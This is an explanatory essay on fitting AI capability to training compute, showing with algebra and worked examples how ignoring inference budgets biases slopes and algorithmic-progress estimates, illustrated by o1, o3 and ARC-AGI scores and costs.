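# Inference budgets and the fitting of AI capability to training compute

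## Fitting capability to training compute, and how a thinking budget enters the fit

Forecasters commonly plot language models' capability against the amount of computing, or "compute", used to train them, then fit a curve and extend it to future models. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications, performed during training. For years, that total and the release date were nearly all a forecaster needed to know about a model. In late 2024, OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Since then, a model's score has also depended on how much compute it may use while working on a task. Most of the datasets used to fit the curves omit this second quantity. The omission biases the regression in a predictable way, and the size of the bias can be worked out with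 a few lines of algebra.

### Two kinds of compute

A language model contains a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Forecasters still use two approximations from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). A model with N parameters performs about 2N operations to process one token and about 6N to train on one. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. Inference compute, also called test-time compute, is the number of operations a trained model uses while working on a task, or about 2N for every token it reads or writes.

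*CWM* (2025), the technical report on an open code-writing model, explains the factors 2 and 6. In the forward pass, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives the factor of 2. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the error would change with each weight and each layer input. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, or about 4 operations per weight per token, which brings the total to 6.

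A hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Generating a 200-token answer takes 4 × 10¹³ FLOP, and a 50,000-token chain of thought takes 10¹⁶ FLOP. The chain of thought uses 250 times as much compute as the short answer, but still only about two billionths of the training compute. However, the developer trains the model only once and runs inference for every question.

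Both formulas are approximate. Many current models use only some of their weights on each token, and for these N counts only the active weights. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) reports that OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has 117 billion parameters but uses 5.1 billion per token. Kaplan and colleagues also dropped a term that grows with the length of the preceding text, because their models processed only 1,024 tokens at a time. In their standard design, this term equals 2N when the number of tokens is twelve times the model's width, or 120,000 tokens for a width of 10,000. A very long chain of thought can therefore take noticeably more compute per token than 2N.

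### From a benchmark score to a forecast

The earliest fits predicted loss, a measure of how badly a model guesses the next token of ordinary text. In the 2020 experiments, loss fell as a power of training compute with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute cut loss by roughly 11 percent. This measurement involves no thinking budget, because the model makes one forward pass per token and the researcher compares its guess with the actual next token. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still recommends loss for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not depend on the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. Models learn to reason at length in this second stage, so forecasters have to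 use benchmarks to predict reasoning ability.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a marking scheme, and the score is usually the share a model gets right. Scores cannot pass 100 percent, so they cannot rise in a straight line for ever. Plotted against the logarithm of training compute they trace an S: flat while almost every task is too hard, steep in the middle, flat again near the ceiling. Statisticians straighten the S with the logit, log(score / (1 − score)), and fit

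logit(score) = α + β · log(training compute).

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tested how well this holds across 77 models from 21 families. A family is a set of models that one developer trained at several sizes with much the same recipe. A single "general capability" number, a weighted average of standard benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models. Within families with consistent recipes, this number rose linearly with log training compute, and the line explained over 90 percent of the variance. The families differed in how efficiently they turned compute into capability. An S-shaped curve also describes the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits one to the share of problems a model solves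 as this stage proceeds.

The fullest example of such a fit comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study by the research group Epoch AI with Google DeepMind. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Every model gets one capability number and every benchmark a difficulty and a slope, and the S-curve links the gap between capability and difficulty to the expected score. In a second step they relate capability to training compute F:

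capability = k · log(F) + b.

The slope k measures how much capability increases with training compute. The intercept b rises over the years as developers find better methods. This rise is algorithmic progress, and it means later models need less training compute to reach the same capability. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed falls about sixfold a year. Their range is wide, from 1 to 50, because their estimates of k differ so much between families.

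The fits appeal to forecasters because they separate the effect of spending from the effect of method. Chips, power and money limit future training runs, and a forecaster who knows how much past progress came from scale can estimate the effect of a slowdown in scale. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) does this for the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model can complete with a stated probability. Its compute series for OpenAI covers training and experiments but not inference.

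People who study takeoff, the possible period in which AI systems speed up AI research itself, need the other half of the split. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, describes a feedback loop in which a higher capability index means more research labour, which increases total research effort, which raises the index again. Whether the loop accelerates with compute held fixed depends on how much capability a given amount of research effort produces. The relationship between training compute and capability also matters to regulators. A team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which makes sense only if training compute is a fair guide to what a model can do.

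### Why inference dropped out of the early fits, and how it came back

Before o1, answers in a typical evaluation were a single letter or a few sentences. Ruan and colleagues took their scores from standardised leaderboards and test software, and used only base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. As a result, the number of tokens per question barely varied between models and could not change the slope of a fitted line.

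The models did differ in inference compute in one respect, because a larger model performs more operations per token, but this did not distort the fit. In the 2020 experiments, the best model size grew as the 0.73 power of training compute, so a run with ten times the training compute went with a model about five times as large, which used about five times as much compute per token. Neither increase was available without the other, so the slope on training compute rightly included both.

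Evaluators now have three main ways to use more compute on a question. The simplest is a longer chain of thought, in which the model writes intermediate steps, checks them and revises. Many developers offer an effort setting (such as low, medium or high) that changes how long the model reasons. All the extra compute goes into one line of reasoning, so if the model starts with the wrong approach, it has to detect the mistake itself.

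It can also make parallel attempts, answering the same question many times. A rule then picks one answer, for instance by majority vote or with a program that checks each candidate. A model that succeeds on 20 percent of independent attempts will produce at least one right answer in ten tries 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but its score reaches 89 percent only if the rule picks a right answer whenever there is one. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, point out that with an imperfect judge, more candidates can even make the result worse, because a larger pool contains more wrong answers that the judge happens to rate highly. They also describe a hybrid, a search that scores unfinished answers and uses further compute only on the promising ones.

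The third way is a longer agent run. An agent is a model with tools. It runs a command, reads the output, tries something else, and may continue for hundreds of turns. Because it keeps rereading its history, evaluators count the tokens it reads as well as those it writes, and the totals get very large. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, a UK AI Security Institute study, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) allowed 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt in their main experiment.

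The inference budget is the limit an evaluation puts on all this for each task, in tokens, dollars, turns or time. A model's capability curve plots its score against this budget. Hariri and colleagues define the curve as the average score of the procedure's output when its total cost may not exceed the budget, averaged over tasks and over the procedure's randomness. They add that the curve is not guaranteed to rise.

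Where it does rise, it often rises by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in tokens, a pattern known as log-linear scaling. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord plotted Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at several thinking lengths and found nearly straight lines on a logarithmic token axis. On a set of hard mathematics problems, chains of thought up to 30 times as long added 28 percentage points, or about 19 points per tenfold increase. Over a wider range such lines become S-curves, as Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* shows, but a straight line fits the middle of the range well enough.

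### The bias from leaving inference out

Suppose then that capability, on some scale where the S has already been straightened, follows

capability = a + b · log(training) + c · log(inference) + error,

with logarithms to base 10. The coefficient b is the number of points that ten times the training compute adds at a fixed budget, and c is the number that ten times the tokens adds for a fixed model. Inference means tokens per task in this equation, so the higher cost per token of a larger model stays inside b, as it did in the older fits.

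A forecaster without token data regresses capability on log(training) alone. The slope of such a regression is the covariance of the two variables divided by the variance of log(training). Putting the equation above in place of capability gives

fitted slope = b + c · d,

where d is the slope one would get from regressing log(inference) on log(training) across the same models. (The error has to be unrelated to training compute, or a further term appears.) The bias is therefore a product. It vanishes if extra tokens do nothing, and it vanishes if budgets have no tendency to rise or fall with training compute. Otherwise it stays, however many models the forecaster collects.

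As an invented example, let b = 10 and c = 4, and let the newer models have 10 times the training compute of the older ones and use 30 times as many tokens. The base-10 logarithm of 30 is about 1.48, so d is about 1.48 and the fitted slope is 10 + 4 × 1.48, or about 15.9.

| Invented model | Training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per task | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10²⁴ | 1,000 | 100 |
| Newer | 10²⁵ | 30,000 | 115.9 |
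| Newer, at the older model's budget | 10²⁵ | 1,000 | 110 |

The forecaster concludes from the first two rows that ten times the training compute adds 15.9 points. When both models use 1,000 tokens, it adds 10. Someone who trusts the fit and wants another 20 points without raising the token budget will plan for 18 times the training compute but need 100 times.

The simple fit can predict the next model's score without the true b, provided that budgets keep growing in step with training runs. In that case b + c · d is exactly the right slope, and the fit will look excellent. This probably explains why such fits have kept performing respectably. But that growth is hard to sustain. At 30 times per generation, the next model in the example needs 900,000 tokens per task and the one after it 27 million, and somebody has to pay for them on every task. Once budgets stop growing, the slope falls from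 15.9 to 10, even though the effect of training compute has not changed.

The defence also fails for policy, because a cap on training compute limits one term of the equation but not the other, inference compute. In the example, a developer could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute by using about 300 times more inference compute (2.5 orders of magnitude). Ruiloba Portilla estimates from public benchmark data that the increase needed is smaller, about 25 times (1.4 orders of magnitude).

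The bias can also run the other way. If the sample pairs small models at their highest effort settings with large models that answer at once, d is negative. At d = −0.5 the fitted slope drops to 8, and training compute looks less useful than it is. Even when d is zero, omitting the thinking budget adds noise to the fit, because two evaluations of the same model at budgets a hundredfold apart differ by 8 points. Ho and colleagues list GPT-5 and o3 at high effort, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 64,000 tokens of thinking and the non-reasoning GPT-4o in a single table of capabilities. They acknowledge, however, that scores often depend heavily on inference compute.

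### A time trend on top

Most fits also include the date, since many forecasters want to measure algorithmic progress. This adds a term g · t to the equation, where t is time in years and g is the number of points a year that better methods contribute. If tokens per task grow tenfold a year among models with the same training compute, then with c = 4 this growth adds another 4 points a year. The regression has no term for tokens, so its time coefficient is g + 4.

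Dividing by b converts this to a saving in training compute. Four points at 10 points per order of magnitude is 0.4 orders of magnitude, which is a factor of 10^0.4, or about 2.5. The forecaster therefore reports 2.5-fold algorithmic progress a year even if g is zero and nobody has found any better method. If methods did improve threefold a year, the forecaster would report 7.5-fold progress, because the two factors multiply.

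The study's design determines which coefficient absorbs the error. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so its effect is hard to separate from that of time. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of what earlier estimates attributed to time may have come from growing scale. Token use has also grown, and ordinary regression struggles to distinguish the three trends. Ho and colleagues partly avoid this problem by estimating k within three families of Meta's LLaMA models, where the recipe stays the same. None of these are reasoning models, so longer thinking should not distort k. Any contribution it makes among the frontier models they go on to study is therefore included in b, as algorithmic progress.

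The published estimates have risen. Earlier work on pretraining, with data up to 2023, found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about threefold a year. A LessWrong post, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, tracked the smallest training run that reached each score on a composite index, using models from 2023 to 2025, and found a fall of 16-fold or 60-fold a year, depending on the averaging method. Much of the gap is unrelated to tokens, because the newer figure includes post-training and also reflects the ease of catching up with a rival by training on a stronger model's output. The individual results range from about twofold to about 30,000-fold, so any average of them is hard to trust.

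In the comments on the post, a critic listed reasoning training among the reasons to think the estimate too high. The post's author replied that learning to reason is algorithmic progress, like the switch to a new architecture, but conceded that inference might be substituting for training compute in a way that makes the comparison improper. The critic answered that training compute used to be a good proxy for the resources a capability requires, but that reasoning models had changed this.

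Both views are partly right, and the equation shows where each applies. A model that does better after reasoning training at the same number of tokens has improved in the sense of g, while one that does better because it now writes 30 times as much has moved along its capability curve, and its users pay for the extra tokens every time. Ord tried to separate the two effects by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its presumed base model, and attributed between 63 and 92 percent of the gain on three benchmarks to the extra tokens. The comparison covers only one pair of models and rests on a guess about the base model. It also doesn't settle how much of the gain to credit to the training, since the base model could not have made use of the extra tokens without it.

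The same ambiguity affects claims that progress has accelerated. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its capability index has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. A jump in the growth rate of thinking budgets would produce such a break by itself. The estimated date is some months before o1, which is weak evidence against thinking tokens being the whole explanation, but a breakpoint fitted to so few frontier models is not precise to the month. Davidson cites part of the recent speed-up, using reinforcement learning as the example, as evidence that research effort produces more capability than it used to. That inference is too strong to the extent that longer thinking produced the speed-up.

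Tokens per task have risen partly because models now take on larger tasks, including jobs that would take a person hours or days. The calculation above should include only the growth in tokens on tasks of a given size, because using the raw growth in tokens per task would correct too much. To account for task size, Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* proposes measuring a model's spending as a fraction of what a human would cost for the same job.

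### When stronger models gain more per token

So far a tenfold larger budget has added the same c points to every model. If stronger models make better use of extra tokens, the equation needs an interaction term:

capability = a + b · x + c · z + h · x · z,

where x is log training compute counted from 10²⁴ FLOP and z is log tokens counted from 1,000. Ten times the tokens now adds c + h · x points. With the invented values c = 4 and h = 2, that makes 4 points for a model at 10²⁴ FLOP and 6 for one at 10²⁵. The slope on training compute changes as well, to b + h · z, which is 10 when everyone gets 1,000 tokens and 14 when everyone gets 100,000. Two laboratories could each hold budgets perfectly constant, choose different constants, and publish different values for the worth of training compute, both of them right.

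In this version the curves diverge, and the model with more training compute stays ahead at any realistic budget. The problem is worse when models differ in training recipe as well as scale. For example, a large model P might answer well without thinking and gain little from it, while a smaller model Q has had extensive reasoning training.

| Tokens per task | P (invented) | Q (invented) |
|---|---|---|
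| 1,000 | 100 | 97 |
| 10,000 | 102 | 103 |
| 100,000 | 104 | 109 |

The curves cross at about 5,600 tokens. P is more capable below that budget, and Q is more capable above it. A single capability number for each model would rank one of them first at every budget, which is wrong on one side of the crossing. If we average over budgets, the ranking depends on which budgets we include. P leads by 101 to 100 over the first two rows, but Q leads by 103 to 102 over all three. If the curves were parallel, the gap would be the same in every row, and one number per model would capture it.

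Differences in slope are easy to find in real data, but they need careful interpretation. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-120b with gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort. OpenAI released the two models on the same day, having trained the smaller one with about a ninth of the compute. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per extra token. On tau2-bench, a test of agents in conversations with customers, the smaller one gained more. Yet the larger model scored higher at every budget on every benchmark in the comparison, so the curves never crossed. An index would therefore rank the two models correctly at any budget, but it could still misstate the gap between them, and a fit to training compute depends on the size of such gaps.

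The S-curve makes such slopes harder to interpret. A model near a benchmark's ceiling has few points left to gain, and a model near the floor gains few at first, so two models can have different slopes in percentage points even when extra tokens add the same amount to their underlying capability. This may explain the tau2-bench result, since Ruiloba Portilla suspects that the tasks are easy enough for the small model to do well on them. A crossing is harder to attribute to the S-curve, because more capability always means a higher score on the same benchmark. If two models' scores change places, their capabilities have too, apart from sampling noise.

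The evidence conflicts on whether newer models generally gain more from large budgets. In a half-yearly comparison of public results, Ruiloba Portilla finds no consistent trend in the gain per token. McFadyen and colleagues find that newer models' lead usually grows with the budget, though not on every benchmark. The second result deserves more weight because it comes from running the models under one protocol, while the first relies on scores that different evaluators produced in different ways.

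Even a full set of curves treats "budget" as one quantity. Hariri and colleagues warn against this because a million tokens can go into a single chain of thought, a hundred parallel attempts or an agent run, and these are different procedures that fail in different ways. On the same questions and at the same cost, P might score higher than Q when both make many short attempts and lower when both think at length.

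## OpenAI's o1 and o3: one model with many scores

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 with a chart of the model's accuracy on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong high-school mathematicians. The chart, in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), plots accuracy with one attempt per question against training compute in the left panel and inference compute in the right, with compute on a logarithmic scale in both. Accuracy rises steadily in each panel.

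OpenAI put no numbers on either compute axis, so readers could see that more thinking helped but not how much more was needed to gain ten points. The left panel covered only reinforcement learning and left out pretraining, so it did not show how o1's score depended on total training compute, the quantity forecasters use.

In the text of its announcement, OpenAI reported three AIME scores for o1. The model solved 74 percent of the problems with one attempt each, 83 percent with a majority vote over 64 attempts, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000 attempts. The vote added about 5 points per tenfold increase in compute. Going from 64 to 1,000 attempts added about 8 points per tenfold increase, but OpenAI also changed the selection rule, so that gain can't all be attributed to compute. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, the same 64-way vote added less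 than one point.

The next day, ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs reasoning benchmarks, published its own tests of the o1 models in *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). It argued that once thinking time can vary, there is "no objective way to report a single benchmark score". It also complained that OpenAI had fixed o1 at one point on its curve and hidden which one.

### o3 at 6 samples and at 1,024

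ARC Prize's benchmark, ARC-AGI, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, before and after a transformation, and has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Two people who attempted the original private tasks scored 97 and 98 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). GPT-3 scored zero in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024.

In December 2024, OpenAI invited ARC Prize to test a preview of its next reasoning model, o3, at two levels of compute. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives these results for the 100 tasks of the "semi-private" set, which ARC Prize does not publish:

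| Samples per task | Score | Tokens, all tasks | Cost per task | Minutes per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 | 1.3 |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 | 13.8 |

ARC Prize puts the difference in compute at roughly 172 times, which is close to the ratios of samples (171) and tokens (170) between the two runs. Dividing tokens by tasks and samples gives about 56,000 tokens per sample in both runs, so all the preview's extra compute went into more parallel attempts rather than longer reasoning in each one.

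The dollar figures are less reliable than the token counts. ARC Prize first priced the 6-sample run on its 400 public tasks at $6,677 and gave no cost for the 1,024-sample run. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, multiplied that figure by 172 and got about $1.15 million. ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, which was ten times as high, in March 2025, and to that of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens, in December 2025. The $26 and $4,560 in the table come from this last revision. ARC Prize seems to have missed one entry, because the 6-sample public run is still listed at $66,772, while its 111 million tokens would cost $8,880 at the new price. The compute did not change, so a capability curve drawn against dollars would have moved twice without any new measurement.

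### What ten times the compute added

The second run used 172 times as much compute as the first, or about 2.24 orders of magnitude more. It scored 11.8 points higher, or about 5.3 points per tenfold increase in compute.

In log-odds, the straightened scale forecasters use for fitting, the score rose from 1.14 to 1.95 (natural logarithms). That is 0.36 per tenfold increase, which multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 1.4. The semi-private set has only 100 tasks, so this estimate depends on a difference of about a dozen solved tasks. The effect was almost the same on the 400 public tasks, where the same increase in samples raised the score from 82.8 to 91.5 percent, a log-odds gain of 0.80 against 0.81 on the semi-private set. The gain in percentage points was smaller on the public tasks, at 8.7, because the model started closer to the ceiling.

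A straight line on a logarithmic axis means

score = s + c · log(budget / starting budget),

where s is the score at the starting budget and c is the gain per tenfold increase. With c at 5.3 and a start at $26 per task, the first 5.3 points cost another $234, the next 5.3 another $2,340, and the next $23,400. Each gain is the same size as the one before and costs ten times as much.

Repeated attempts produce this pattern when puzzles vary widely in difficulty. Suppose a model solves one puzzle on a tenth of its attempts, another on a hundredth and a third on a thousandth, and that a checker recognises a right answer. The model will need about 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts to solve them. If there are equally many puzzles at each of these rates, every tenfold increase in attempts will solve the same number of new puzzles. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had found this pattern on ARC-AGI before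 o1 came out. He had GPT-4o write 2,048 programs per task, tested them on the example grids and scored 43 percent. ARC Prize later wrote that nobody could have reached o3's results by giving GPT-4 more compute. That's probably true of o3's 87.5 percent, but sampling had already raised GPT-4o's score well above 5 percent.

The line has to bend as it nears 100 percent. Extending o3's two scores in points and in log-odds gives different predictions for larger runs:

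| Compute, relative to the 1,024-sample run | Straight line in points | Straight line in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 10 | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 93.5% |
| 1,000 | 103.3% | 95.4% |

The last entry in the middle column is impossible. The right-hand column approaches 100 percent without reaching it, but even those values may be too high. If a majority vote picks the answer, drawing more samples won't help on a puzzle where the model's most common answer is wrong. Even at 1,024 samples, o3 failed about 9 percent of the public tasks, though ARC Prize considered them straightforward for people. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that curves for newer models also tend to level off as thinking time grows.

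### Is a logarithmic gain disappointing?

In his January 2025 essay for Forethought, Ord objected to how people were reading these charts. A logarithmic scale is usually on the vertical axis, where it makes exponential growth look modest. On the horizontal axis, it makes the result look more impressive by hiding how fast the costs rise. Ord described the relationship as a "disappointing logarithmic increase" and pointed out that exponentially rising cost is typical of brute force. He guessed that o1 did better than brute force, but he had little to test this with because OpenAI didn't number the axis.

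Ord also noticed that nobody had tested o1 and o3 at the same cost. The smaller o3 run used more than 10 times as much inference compute as o1 at its low setting, and the larger run used more than 1,000 times as much. The jump from o1's 32 percent to o3's 88 percent therefore reflected both a better model and a much bigger inference budget. OpenAI had also trained the o3 preview on 75 percent of ARC-AGI's public training tasks. Ord concluded that the results were only weak evidence about the pace of progress, which seems right because the model, the budget and the training data all changed at once.

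His forecast was less accurate. He estimated that the larger run cost about $3,000 per task, compared with $3 for a person, and assumed that better algorithms and cheaper chips would together cut costs about fourfold a year. At that rate, costs would fall a thousandfold in five years. His best guess was that AI systems would beat 88 percent at human-level cost in less than six years.

Falling prices can produce steady progress even when scores rise only logarithmically with compute. If compute gets r times cheaper each year, a fixed sum buys r times as much of it, and the score rises by c · log(r) points a year. With c at 5.3 and Ord's figure of a fourfold fall in price each year, the score rises 3.2 points a year with no increase in spending. Ord had allowed for this, so the dispute is about how fast costs fall.

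They fell much faster than he expected. In December 2025 OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent at $11.64 per task, which ARC Prize described as a 390-fold improvement in efficiency in one year. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 93.0 percent at $1.88 by February 2026. That was less than Ord's figure for a human, about 14 months after the o3 preview. ARC Prize's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731* records that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 89.0 percent at two cents per task in July 2026. That is roughly 200,000 times cheaper than o3's larger run 19 months earlier. The rate Ord expected would have made it about nine times cheaper.

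Cheaper tokens explain none of the first drop in cost. Willison lists GPT-5.2 Pro at $168 per million output tokens, about twice the price ARC Prize now applies to the o3 preview. At that price, GPT-5.2 Pro's $11.64 per task buys at most 69,000 output tokens. The larger o3 run used 57 million tokens per task across 1,024 samples, so 69,000 tokens is little more than one sample. Vahdati and colleagues also attribute most of the fall in cost to fewer parallel attempts.

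The 390-fold figure also depends on which o3 run we start from. GPT-5.2 Pro cost a little under half as much as the 6-sample run, which cost $26, and scored 15 points more. That is a large improvement, but most of the factor of 390 comes from the extra cost of raising o3's score by its last 12 points.

So "disappointing" is a fair word for what a buyer could get from o3 in December 2024, when scoring 12 points higher cost 172 times as much. Later models reached the higher score without all that sampling, so the 2024 result doesn't imply that it would stay expensive for years. Some of the improvement may be specific to these puzzles. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* reports that laboratories now tune their systems to ARC's logic, and Vahdati and colleagues say they cannot separate better reasoning from such tuning or from leaked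 data. But the two-cent DeepSeek model also scored 61.4 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set in the same format, at four cents per task. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 had scored under 3 percent on that set at low and medium effort.

### The score that goes in the table

By late 2026 the strongest models score close to the maximum on all three ARC-AGI benchmarks. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 and 100 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive games whose rules the player has to discover. Models from Google and Anthropic also score 98.5 percent on ARC-AGI-1, so that benchmark no longer separates them. Much smaller systems have improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams in ARC Prize's 2026 competition passed 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2. The best scored 91.25 percent, up from 24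 percent for the previous year's winner.

One model can still have very different scores. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* tested this September 2026 model with two harnesses, the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard harness, which carries over only the notes the model saves, it scored between 17.5 and 62.7 percent depending on the effort setting. With a harness that also preserves its hidden reasoning between requests, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for GPT-5.6 in July. Under the standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort cost less in total than its run with no reasoning ($26,098 compared with $49,791) and scored 27 points higher. The one-row table lists GPT-6 at 99.95 percent.

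The choice would have been harder for o3. The model OpenAI released in April 2025 was not the one ARC Prize had tested in December. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was tuned for chat and products, had less inference compute available, and was not directly trained on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports 41 percent at low effort and 53 percent at medium. At high effort, o3 answered only 37 of the 100 tasks and got 82 percent of those right. ARC Prize kept that run off its leaderboard because o3 had answered so few tasks, and warned that the 82 percent probably overstated the model's ability, since the tasks that finished first tended to be easier. A complete run was available by June, and ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner* lists o3 at high effort with 60.8 percent, at 50 cents per task.

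| System | Setting | Score on ARC-AGI-1, semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples | 87.5% |
| o3 preview, December 2024 | 6 samples | 75.7% |
| Released o3, June 2025 test | High effort | 60.8% |
| Released o3, April 2025 test | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, April 2025 test | Low effort | 41% |

A dataset with one row for "o3" would have listed 87.5 percent if its compilers used the highest verified score, or 75.7 percent if they applied ARC Prize's $10,000 limit on the cost of a run. If they counted only the released model at its best complete setting, they would have listed 53 percent in April and 60.8 percent in June. The gap between 53 and 87.5 percent is 1.8 in log-odds, as much as a 100,000-fold increase in inference compute would add at the preview's slope. Part of that gap reflects a change of model, but the preview's scores of 75.7 and 87.5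 percent came from a single trained model, so the row would have shown the same training compute with either score.

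## From GPT-4o to o1: thinking converted into training compute

When OpenAI moved from GPT-4o to o1, benchmark scores rose a great deal while training compute hardly changed. In 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, and their central estimate was about ten times as much as it had. They treated o1 as GPT-4o with added reasoning training, which they thought had probably used less than 20 percent of GPT-4o's training compute. The tenfold figure depends on how long the model thinks, but later writers, including Ruiloba Portilla, have quoted it without a token budget.

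The estimate measures compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the effect of some other improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) explains how to calculate it for improvements that developers add after pretraining. The simplest method compares a small model that has the improvement with a large model that lacks it. If the small model performs better, the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's is a lower bound on the gain. Ho and Berg instead fitted a curve to the scores of unimproved models at several scales and read the gain directly from the curve.

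### Reading training compute off an S-curve

They took OpenAI's GPT series and fitted the usual S-curve to it, logit(score) = α + β · log(C), where C is pretraining compute. They then took the reasoning model's score s, solved the curve for the compute C* at which an ordinary GPT model would reach it, and divided by the compute C₀ of the non-reasoning counterpart:

log(C*) = (logit(s) − α) / β, and gain = C* / C₀.

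Suppose, as a made-up example, that the ordinary model lies on the curve at 50 percent and the reasoning model scores 75 percent, a difference of 1.10 in log-odds. If ten times the compute adds 1 to the log-odds, the gain is 10^1.10, or about 13. If it adds 1.5, the gain is about 5, and if it adds 0.7, the gain is about 37. The slope β is in the exponent, so a moderate error in β causes a large error in the gain.

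Ho and Berg estimated a gain of about 9 for o1 on GPQA Diamond. They repeated the calculation on two competition mathematics benchmarks, MATH Level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and with o1-preview and o3 in place of o1. The estimates lay between 1 and 100, centred near 10. The o3 estimate is the least certain because o3 may be based on GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o.

Later GPT models had better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the fitted curve attributes the whole improvement to compute. This probably makes β too large and the estimated gain too small. C* can also be unattainable in practice, since there isn't enough text in the world for a pretraining run many orders of magnitude larger than today's.

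The capability scale of Ho and colleagues gives a second estimate of the same quantity. GPT-4o scores 1.77 on this scale, and o1 at high effort scores 2.28. Capability rises by 0.168 for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, so the gap of 0.51 corresponds to e^(0.51 / 0.168), or about 21 times the compute. Their three LLaMA families have slopes between 0.12 and 0.20, which give estimates from 13 to 70 times. The two methods use slopes from different model families and give a similar order of magnitude, but they aren't independent, since both draw on Epoch AI's benchmark data.

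A tenfold gain would be large for a single step. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the training compute needed for a given capability falls, which amount to a halving every six to eight months. At that rate, a tenfold fall takes 20 to 27 months.

### Splitting the gain between training and thinking

OpenAI's o1 has no setting that turns thinking off, so its scores can't show how much of the gain came from the training and how much from the extra tokens. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can either answer directly or use "extended thinking" up to a chosen number of tokens. Ho and Berg therefore calculated the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet (the October 2024 version) to 3.7 without extended thinking, and then to 3.7 at three thinking budgets.

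Dividing the gain with thinking by the gain without it gives the contribution of extended thinking, which was roughly equal to that of reasoning training. Because gains multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain is about 3.2-fold from each.

The calculation assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. Ho and Berg find that plausible because Anthropic described 3.7 with thinking turned off as an "upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". But an upgrade could also include new pretraining data or other post-training, and the calculation would count any resulting gains as effects of reasoning training.

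The even split has a more serious problem. With extended thinking off, 3.7 produces two to three times as many tokens as 3.5, and turning it on multiplies the output by a further 10 to 20. So even without thinking, the two models differ in both training and answer length. Ho and Berg point this out but don't correct the split.

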